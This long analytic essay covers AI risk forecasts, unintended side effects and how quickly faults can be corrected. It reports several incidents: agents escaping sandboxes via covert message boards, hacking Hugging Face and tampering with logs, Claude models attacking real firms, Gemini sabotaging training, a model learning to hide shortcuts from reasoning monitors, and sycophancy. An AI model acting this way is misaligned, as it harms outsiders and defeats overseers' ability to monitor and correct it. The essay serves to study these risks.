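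Marcus dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction. Malcolm Murray, a specialist in AI risk management, gave a more useful objection in January 2026. He argued that AI's abilities remain very uneven and that it would need many more practical skills to cope with the complexity of the real world, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which cites The Guardian.

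Using OpenAI's and Google's data on AI's success at real research work, Naam has since found that *AI 2027* overstates the length of the tasks AI can handle by a factor of more than 100. *AI 2027* had allowed for a smaller gap between tests and real work. Even if AI improved at real tasks as fast as it has on METR's tests, closing a hundredfold gap would take two to four years.

His figures are a good reason to doubt that AI will take over research completely in 2027, but less of a reason to doubt a large speed-up before then, since Anthropic reached twice its old pace while AI was mainly assisting people. Even thezvi, who has long expected fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are now overreacting.

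### Paul Christiano's forecast

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave three lectures warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and later headed safety at the US government's main AI testing body. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

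Christiano (2026) would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says that he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to compare with, so any figure is a subjective opinion.

In a November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He named two recent developments that had changed his mind: AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and METR's finding about Anthropic (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He also said his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress.

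His figures show why it helps to separate the question of when superintelligence will arrive from how dangerous it would be. He thinks it is less likely than not to arrive within a year. Combining his estimate for that with the even odds of a takeover he gives for reckless development, the chance of both is about 17 per cent. That roughly fits his statement that going full speed ahead would carry a risk of significantly more than 10 per cent over the next year. Someone who accepted his view of the danger but gave superintelligence only a 5 per cent chance of arriving that soon would get 2.5 per cent.

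He argues partly by analogy with mathematics, where AI produced a flood of results in October, and asks what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). This is a large concession, since mathematical proofs can be tested without training runs, and a shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the most serious objections to an explosion.

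### Whether past errors make an explosion more likely

Forecasters' record of underestimating AI doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is likely. Most of their errors concerned test scores and revenue, which can beat expectations without any self-sustaining acceleration. Companies were adding staff, money and chips very quickly throughout the period, so AI would have improved fast even if r were below 1.

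Suppose someone starts with even odds on an explosion. They think forecasters had an 80 per cent chance of falling this far behind if an explosion is coming, and a 60 per cent chance if the loop will fizzle. The forecasting record should then raise their estimate from 50 per cent to about 57. The numbers are made up, but the shift is small whenever forecasters would have been about as likely to fall this far behind in either case.

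In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the computing power it might need with the amount companies could afford. Her central date fell in the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late. In 2023, Tom Davidson added recursive self-improvement to the calculation, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that leaving out self-improvement cannot explain why progress ran ahead of the original forecast, because self-improvement had barely begun to have any effect.

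Some recent forecasting errors concern acceleration itself. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2. Together with Kokotajlo's 4 per cent, this is better evidence for a strong feedback loop than any FrontierMath score. But people and new chips were helping to drive that loop, and no one has yet been able to test forecasts of what would happen without them.

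There is also no simple rule for correcting new forecasts based on how earlier ones fared. Someone who had learned to expect every AI development sooner than forecast would have done well on mathematics and badly on employment. This correction works best for forecasts of when AI will be able to do a particular kind of research task, because those most resemble the forecasts that were wrong before.

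Forecasts of catastrophe have no track record. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent should rise if they chose it because they expected slow progress. If they chose it because they thought people would notice a dangerous system and deal with it in time, the surprises of the past two years give much less reason to raise it. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who predict well over five to eight years also hold different views on existential risk when its forecasts for 2030 resolve, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

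## What counts as an unintended side effect, with cases from 2025 and 2026

The argument for superintelligence risk depends on AI systems doing harm, however fast they improve. The side-effects premise concerns one kind of harm: results of building or using an AI system that its makers neither intended nor predicted. In July 2026, for example, during a test of how well they could hack, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems to look for the test's answers.

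### What the definition leaves out

Misuse doesn't count as an unintended side effect, because someone intends the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, surveillance and influence campaigns. Anthropic could respond by stopping the people who were using Claude as a tool, but a side effect has no culprit to stop.

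Costs that a company foresees and accepts don't count either. Data centres predictably use a lot of electricity, so neighbours can object and officials can refuse permission before construction starts. People can't weigh up a harm in this way if nobody has thought of it.

The side-effects premise also covers harm that a system pursues as a goal, if training produced that hostile goal by accident. Researchers at Anthropic found transcripts in which AI models secretly sabotaged research because they objected to the experiment. In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined the process for training a model. The damage was Gemini's goal, not a side effect of its action. But Google presumably had not set out to build a model that sabotages research, so the tendency itself was a side effect of training.

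A harm counts as unpredicted here if the AI system's developers did not foresee it clearly enough to prevent it or knowingly accept it, even if they expected trouble in general. Researchers had warned for a decade that AI systems would cheat on tests, and OpenAI had cut its models off from the internet, which suggests that it thought they might do harm there. But it had not foreseen that agents in separate tests would find each other and attack another company together.

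### Why people fail to foresee results

The general problem is much older than AI. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published an essay on why deliberate actions often have results nobody anticipated. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, notes that scholars almost unanimously credit the essay with starting the sociological debate about such results.

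Merton's first explanation is ignorance. People rarely know everything that bears on a decision, and they may not have time to find out. Another is error, especially the assumption that whatever worked last time will work again. A test environment that contained last year's AI models may not contain this year's. People may also want the intended result so badly that they don't look for other effects, as when a company rushes to release a product before its rivals. Merton called this the "imperious immediacy of interest". Finally, people may act on principle without considering the consequences, as a developer might when publishing a model's weights out of a belief in open software.

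Merton's last explanation is that a public prediction can change what people do. He thought Marx's forecast of ever more concentrated wealth had encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the concentration. AI testing has a similar problem, because models can read published descriptions of the tests they take.

Merton did not assume that unanticipated results are bad; a drug may turn out to treat a second disease. The side-effects premise therefore needs a reason to expect harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) offers one: people have already arranged much of their surroundings the way they like them, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better.

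### Four sources

*Concrete Problems* had six authors, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. They wanted to shift discussion from imagined superintelligences to faults that engineers could study in ordinary machine learning. The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems, and it illustrates most of them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Three of the four sources below come from the paper.

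1. The objective omits something people value. A robot that earns points only for moving a box across a room will knock over a vase if the vase is in the way.
2. The system games the measure. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess may switch off its camera, or cover the mess with something.
3. Behaviour fails to carry over to new conditions. A cleaning method that is safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.
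4. The harm arises only among many systems or users, because of how they affect each other.

The paper deals mainly with single machines, so it is of little help with the fourth source. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes a good example from a Google DeepMind experiment. The researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 AI agents, which could talk on a forum and store useful findings in a shared library. They told the agents not to cheat and warned that any attempt would be detected.

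In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems. One of them then found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and news of it spread through the library. Within the next 27 minutes, solutions to the remaining problems began to appear, but their proofs were worthless. Nine per cent of the agents exploited the flaw deliberately. Another 5 per cent held back at first but gave in after seeing others get ahead. About 62 per cent never noticed that a cheat existed, and 24 per cent refused to use it, some of whom reported the others.

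The cheat was an ordinary case of gaming a measure, but without the library it would have spoiled only one agent's results instead of the whole experiment. The 5 per cent of agents that gave in might not have cheated if they had been working alone.

### Penalties for side effects

A programmer can take points off when the robot breaks the vase, but cannot list everything else it might damage in an office, which also has electrical sockets, walls, furniture and people. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that the robot would need to know how much each thing around it matters compared with its task, including things its reward leaves out.

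*Concrete Problems* therefore considers a general penalty for changing the environment. In its simplest form, the robot maximises:

R − w × d(s, b)

R is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, and b is a baseline state to compare it with. The function d measures how much the two states differ, and the weight w sets how much that difference matters.

What counts as a side effect depends largely on the baseline. Suppose the robot earns 11 points if it takes the quick route through the vase and 10 if it goes around. While it works, an employee comes in to eat her sandwich. The robot could stop her, but that would take time and reduce its reward to 9. Let d be the number of objects that have changed, not counting the box, and let w be 3. The table shows the robot's score for each action.

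| What the robot does | No penalty | Baseline: the room at the start | Baseline: the room if the robot had done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase, lets her eat | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Goes round the vase, lets her eat | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Goes round the vase, stops her eating | 9 | 9 | 6 |

With no penalty for side effects, the robot breaks the vase. If the penalty measures changes from the room's starting state, the robot leaves the vase intact, but it scores highest by stopping anyone from eating the sandwich. An eaten sandwich counts as a change no matter who eats it. For the same reason, the robot would try to stop people from moving chairs or opening their post.

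Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing solves this, because the employee would have eaten her sandwich anyway. But doing nothing can be harmful. A robot that stops while holding a heavy box may drop it, and a self-driving car that stops steering may crash. Amodei and colleagues suggest using a known safe way of doing the job as the baseline instead, but someone must first have found one.

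In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind found that a robot penalized for side effects may undo its own work. They imagined a robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the penalty is measured against a baseline in which the robot did nothing and the vase broke, the robot can collect its reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Their solution was to update the baseline at every step, so that the robot compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

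Measuring change is also difficult. A spinning fan can count as a constant feature of a room or as something that never stops changing, depending on how a programmer describes the room. One option is to count only changes that nobody can undo. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple simulated tests, includes one based on the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent can reach its goal by pushing a box either into a corner, where the box is stuck permanently, or to a place from which the agent can push it back. Penalties for irreversible actions had given promising results, but only on toy problems like this one.

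The weight, w, can be too small or too large. In the last column of the table, any w below 1 is too small to save the vase. If w is 3 and a useful job worth 10 points unavoidably changes four objects, the robot loses 2 points by doing the job, so it scores higher by standing still. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats the baseline, the measure and the weight as separate design decisions, each with problems that researchers had not solved.

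Later work tried to explain why some changes matter more than others. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to do other jobs afterwards. Breaking a vase then loses the agent more reward than moving a chair, because it rules out any later job that needs the vase. The method counts only jobs that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing, so that the agent has no reason to stop people from, say, eating a sandwich. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives this idea a theoretical basis. It shows that if an agent doesn't yet know exactly what people want but will find out later, its best policy is to balance its current task against staying able to do others.

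Nearly all of this research used small simulated worlds. The formula is hard to apply to current systems because there is no agreed way to measure how much an AI agent has changed a company's files, accounts and customer relations. After the July break-in, OpenAI expanded its use of automatic graders, which serve a similar purpose. They score how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded. This replaces the distance d with an assessment of conduct, which avoids the baseline problem but only works for conduct that the grader classifies as bad.

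*Concrete Problems* also suggested penalising an agent for putting itself where it could easily do harm, for example by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. The measures of influence available at the time were inadequate. One gives a button that cuts power to a million homes the same low score as any other two-way choice. Such a penalty looks more useful now that agents can collect passwords and access rights, as OpenAI's did.

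### The flattering ChatGPT update

The simplest recent case from ordinary public use is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI wanted the model to make better use of feedback and the information it stored about each user, but the model became sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

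In May 2025, OpenAI published its conclusion that one new training signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users press to rate answers, had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model can earn good ratings without giving good advice. This is a gamed measure, and it did not require the model to plan anything.

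The harm was greater because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT. That alone doesn't put the case under the fourth source, because each of them would have received the same flattering answers if nobody else had been using it.

Whether OpenAI failed to predict the harm is debatable. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. But some of its expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway. Merton would probably have called this the "imperious immediacy of interest". The case still fits the definition because nobody at OpenAI seems to have understood what the testers had noticed. A company that ignored a clearer warning would be accepting a known risk.

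### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's test in July 2026 was meant to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws, so that the company could choose safeguards before release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and recover hidden text called a flag. To see what the models could do, OpenAI left out many of the safeguards that protect its public products. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

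According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had already found a way around their isolation during training in May. They turned a shared software-installation service into a message board and later used it to reach the internet. Early in July their activity overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

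Agents that were stuck on their tasks then looked for solutions elsewhere. Over several days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents at roughly 1,200.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, when it connected the break-in to a security alert from the day before about unusual activity on its network. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with the overloaded service in July did not know what that meant.

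All four sources seem to have contributed. The agents were gaming a measure, since they tried to get the flags without solving the tasks. The behaviour of earlier agents had made this more likely, because training had rewarded similar cheating. As far as anyone has reported, the score did not count harm to outsiders, so the objective omitted something people value. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages began as a habit from other training, in which it had taught agents to work in teams.

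The agents influenced each other's behaviour. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and carried on. Agents also divided up the work, and some abandoned their own tasks to gather passwords that might help the group. Others read the board and refused to take part. A few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

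The tests made cheating more likely. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have had no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents would have had less reason to look elsewhere for an answer if they could have reported a task as impossible and stopped.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. They had read a public description of the test, which said that finding the flag was not enough. OpenAI's own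 version of the scoring program did not make the extra check, so the agents were attacking another company for no gain in score.

The attack counts as unintended because the definition depends on what the makers intended, and OpenAI did not want Hugging Face attacked. The agents did plan the break-in, and the group continued after one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". But their goal was to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face.

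### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

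All four incidents happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The exercises gave Claude a fictional target and stated that it had no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, it did. Anthropic describes what four different models then did:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database.
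- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, but stopped once it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon the task and could not.

At first Anthropic regarded these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. On that view, the models had carried behaviour that was harmless in an exercise over to the real world, and the main remedy would be to set up the exercises properly. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the partner's environments had been isolated.

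Further experiments changed Anthropic's view of Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points within the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was conclusive. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and classed the behaviour as misaligned.

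Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that it lacked permission. One configuration mistake therefore exposed at least two problems, and a remedy for one might not work for the other. Better information about permission would probably have restrained Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 already had good evidence and explained it away.

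Unlike OpenAI's agents, each of these models worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. These incidents are evidence that such break-ins do not require a group.

### Google's misapplied penalty

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another AI system read it, to catch bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon when the company released the model. The accompanying report describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

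Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its answers became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

Together, the figures are worse than the last pair alone suggests. If the signs in the answers are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number left unmentioned would have risen roughly fourfold, from about 11 to about 46.

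Google found the effect by analysing an existing run. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Here too the system gamed a measure, but this time the measure was part of a safety effort. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The run did no harm outside Google, but a similar mistake in a major model could do a lot of harm, because developers would lose one of their best ways of noticing other faults. Google writes in its report, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason.

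### Whether such faults grow with capability

The number of break-ins could rise as AI becomes more capable, even if models are no more willing than before to overstep their instructions. The break-ins of 2026 involved some of the strongest models of their time, and a much weaker model with the same accidental internet connection would have lacked the skill to break into anything. Companies also started looking much harder for such incidents after July, and Anthropic's January incident came to light only because of that search.

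There is some evidence that the faults themselves are getting worse. OpenAI reports that as models have become more capable, their cheating has become more complex. Most of the cheats it sees are still simple, such as looking up an answer on a public website, but one agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in its test to copy the program it was supposed to write. Complex cheating also became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July break-in. Training can therefore reinforce such cheating, but flawed training tasks may have contributed to the increase as much as capability did.

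The best evidence against the view that capability causes cheating comes from direct comparisons between models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published rates of cheating across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1 per cent. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The three models with the lower rates are among the most capable available, so if capability caused cheating, the order should have been closer to the reverse. How a company trains its models seems to matter more.

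Anthropic's newer models also did better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Behaviour also depends heavily on how a model is set up. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the July test when it ran them with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

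These rates come from tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. thezvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more than earlier Gemini models did. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse elsewhere. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 per cent rate may overstate how often they would do the same to a real company.

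Even a low fault rate can produce many faults. An agent that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time has a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, if the opportunities are independent. If a new model cheats a tenth as often as the old one but people give it a hundred times as many tasks, the total number of cheats rises tenfold. Each fault may also do more damage, because companies give capable agents longer tasks and more access. Google's results fit this pattern. Argon makes up facts less than a third as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, according to thezvi, but Google can no longer rule out that Argon, without safeguards, would be close to giving cyberattackers serious help.

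The falling rates also concern faults that developers already knew about. Companies can write a test for a known fault, train against it and report progress, but side effects are by definition harms they did not predict. Before its incidents came to light, Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. It now has such a test but thinks its testing probably still has other gaps.

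## Why fast growth would leave less time to find and correct faults

Side effects do little lasting damage if people repair them in time, and AI companies have repaired some of theirs. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering ChatGPT update within days, and Anthropic's newer models did severe harm much less often in a simulation of the Mythos 5 break-in. The correction premise is that such repairs will fall behind if AI improves fast enough, because much stronger systems will already be in use by the time an earlier fault is fixed. Cars have unforeseen faults too, but the cars on the road change little in the time engineers take to work out what went wrong.

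### Correction time

A fault's correction time is the time between its first appearance and a working fix. Somebody has to notice the fault, find the cause, develop a fix, check that it works and install it in every affected system. Noticing the fault can take months by itself. One of Anthropic's models carried out a break-in in January 2026, and Anthropic did not learn of it until August.

Suppose a fault takes six months to correct. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software quality, the A in the growth equation, doubles about every 4.5 months. At that rate, quality would double 1.33 times before the fault was corrected, growing about 2.5-fold. If progress were ten times as fast and the correction still took six months, quality would double 13.3 times, growing about 10,000-fold.

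A company whose AI speeds up research may also repair faults faster, however. If growth speeds up by a factor a and correction by a factor b, then in this example:

doublings before the remedy = 1.33 × a/b

| Growth speeds up by (a) | Correction speeds up by (b) | Doublings before the remedy | Rise in software quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.5-fold |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 6-fold |
| 10 | 1 | 13.3 | 10,000-fold |
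| 10 | 2 | 6.7 | 100-fold |
| 10 | 5 | 2.7 | 6-fold |
| 10 | 10 | 1.3 | 2.5-fold |

If repairs speed up as much as capability growth, developers are no worse off than today by this measure. Because doublings compound, even modestly faster repairs help a lot. Making repairs twice as fast cuts the 10,000-fold rise to 100-fold.

Software quality measures neither ability nor danger. Cunningham and colleagues found that each doubling in the past went with a gain of about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a very rough idea of what a 10,000-fold rise would do to ability. At that rate, 1.33 doublings would add 6 points, and the 13.3 doublings in a 10,000-fold rise would add 60. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8 are only 16 points apart. Nobody knows whether the relationship holds over so large a rise, and danger doesn't follow the index either.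 A small gain in hacking may be more dangerous than a large gain in proving theorems, because it may let a model out of its test environment.

The effect of a delay also depends on whether the remedy still works on the newer systems. If it does, developers can apply it late, and the delay adds only the harm done in the meantime. Otherwise, they have to find a new one.

### How speed makes faults harder to find

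Developers now learn a good deal from systems that can cause trouble but are too weak to cause a catastrophe, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could make the jumps in capability between releases larger, so that developers lose the chance to learn from such systems.

The same problem affects testing. Suppose a company tests a new model every three months. At today's pace, software quality rises about 1.6-fold between rounds of tests. At ten times that pace, it would rise about 100-fold, so the last round's results would be a much weaker guide to the model now in use. The company could test every nine days instead, but its testers would then have nine days, rather than three months, to find the same faults.

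Fewer people may also understand what they are testing. Chan and colleagues expect that as people do less of the research, they will lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot problems. There are early signs of this at Anthropic, which quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months. It also quotes a remark about days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes from people who were mostly pleased with their tools, but they come from the company that would have to correct the faults.

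Keeping a person in charge of approvals may not help much. Conitzer compares that person to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, researchers will find it hard to overrule a superhuman system that argues for an even more capable successor.

Faults can also pass from one generation to the next. Anthropic says that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. This could happen by accident, for example if a model with a bad habit writes the training data or grades the answers for the next one. It could also be deliberate. Ord points out that a single unaligned system might corrupt every later system. In an experiment, researchers have already seen Gemini 3.1 Pro undermine another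 model's training. A fault that takes six months to correct might reach one successor if a new generation arrives every year, but six if one arrives every month.

Finally, outsiders wouldn't see much of this. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery, and Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Far fewer people watch a model that only its developer uses. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report.

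### Institutions and Collingridge's dilemma

Fast growth would leave less time to find and correct faults if human decision-making did not speed up as much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, argues that human thought, discussion and learning will not speed up much, and neither will institutions with fixed schedules. It compares a tenfold acceleration to a century of ordinary technological change in which people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Sped up tenfold, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

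The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Fast growth makes both problems worse, because people have less time to observe each system before a stronger one replaces it, and they may come to rely on the new one before they understand it. For example, a laboratory can't easily withdraw a model that writes its code if its engineers have stopped writing code themselves.

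AI is easier to change than most of the technologies that raise this problem. Rerouting a motorway takes years, while OpenAI could change the default model for hundreds of millions of people in days. Changing a model stops being easy once people have downloaded it or other companies have built products that depend on it. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out badly. For an AI company, this might mean keeping the previous model ready for use and making sure that some staff can still do the work without AI.

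### Does AI speed up the repairs too?

The main dispute is about b. Optimists expect AI to speed up safety work about as much as it speeds up everything else. Ord thinks self-improvement would probably favour the processes that create risk over those that reduce it, because capabilities would advance faster than safety research, companies' deliberations and society's ability to respond.

Even in software security, one of the better cases for optimism, AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them. AI can help defenders as well as attackers, and Chan and colleagues think that in largely digital fields like this, threats and remedies could both move at the speed of AI. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, for securing their software. In the project's first weeks, the model found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important systems,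 and defenders couldn't patch them as quickly. A patch may take minutes to write but weeks to install if a hospital or bank has to test it first.

AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. The order of discoveries also matters. Chan and colleagues warn that models with dangerous biological skills might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

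In the six-month example, suppose growth becomes ten times as fast, and AI does some steps of a repair ten times as fast but cannot speed up the rest.

| Part of the six months that AI cannot speed up | New correction time | b | Rise in software quality before the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 months | 10 | 2.5-fold |
| Two months | 2.4 months | 2.5 | 40-fold |
| Four months | 4.2 months | 1.4 | 650-fold |

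Under Amdahl's law, the steps that cannot be sped up limit how much faster faults can be repaired. The same law limits capability growth, since long training runs and scarce chips may stop progress from ever going ten times as fast. Comparing the two is unfair if only safety work is assumed to have slow steps.

Faults in AI systems themselves fall between the two cases. Retraining a model is digital work, and a company can quickly replace a model on its own computers. Downloaded copies are more like the vaccine case, because each owner has to install the fix.

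There is some direct evidence that AI can do the thinking that safety research requires. Anthropic's agents far outperformed two human researchers in the project on supervising stronger models. Anthropic also found that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they reached users. The company says the engineers who missed those bugs were among the best in the world at building such systems.

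However, the supervision project had a score to measure progress, and no such score exists for a fault that nobody has thought of. Even when a score exists, a system may learn to satisfy it without becoming safer, as happened when Google's misapplied penalty taught a model to hide its shortcuts. Automated safety research may therefore remove known faults quickly but find new ones much more slowly.

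Conitzer objects to handing all alignment research over to an AI system. Building that system would be the last alignment work people do, and they would have to get it right without a clear idea of what they were preparing for. He notes that leading models have shown several new safety failures in just two years, and he is not sure that researchers had clearly anticipated them. He calls relying on an automated alignment process a "Hail Mary", though he thinks having one is better than having none.

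His objection is much weaker against partial automation, where AI does experiments and people decide what counts as success. People could then study each system and use it to help check the next. But they would need to stay involved enough to understand the work, and Conitzer doubts they could if self-improvement sped up sharply.

The value of b is also partly a choice. A company with the equivalent of millions of automated researchers can decide how many of them work on safety. If it puts nearly all of them on capability because it fears a rival, correction will lag behind capability even if AI is equally good at both kinds of work.

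### The first critical attempt

Some writers think that even a lot of practice would not be enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people must get alignment right the first time they run a system powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

Developers can practise on weaker systems, but a weak system has no chance of taking over, so its failure to do so proves little about stronger ones. Methods that work on weak systems may also fail on stronger ones. Conitzer notes that in a takeover story Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025, an AI's thoughts drift into a different conceptual language, so monitors that look for bad thoughts no longer recognise them.

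Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that the change might be sudden, and he calls it the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI system's abilities to start carrying over to many new areas at some point, while its good behaviour may not. His reason is that mistaken beliefs and bad methods get corrected when they fail in practice. A program with an error crashes, for example, whatever its author wanted. Nothing corrects bad aims in the same way, since a system can pursue them with accurate beliefs.

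In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano agreed that there would be a first critical attempt, but argued that people could still learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures. If AI improves gradually, weaker versions of the dangerous faults should appear first. They would serve as warnings, and researchers could practise on them.

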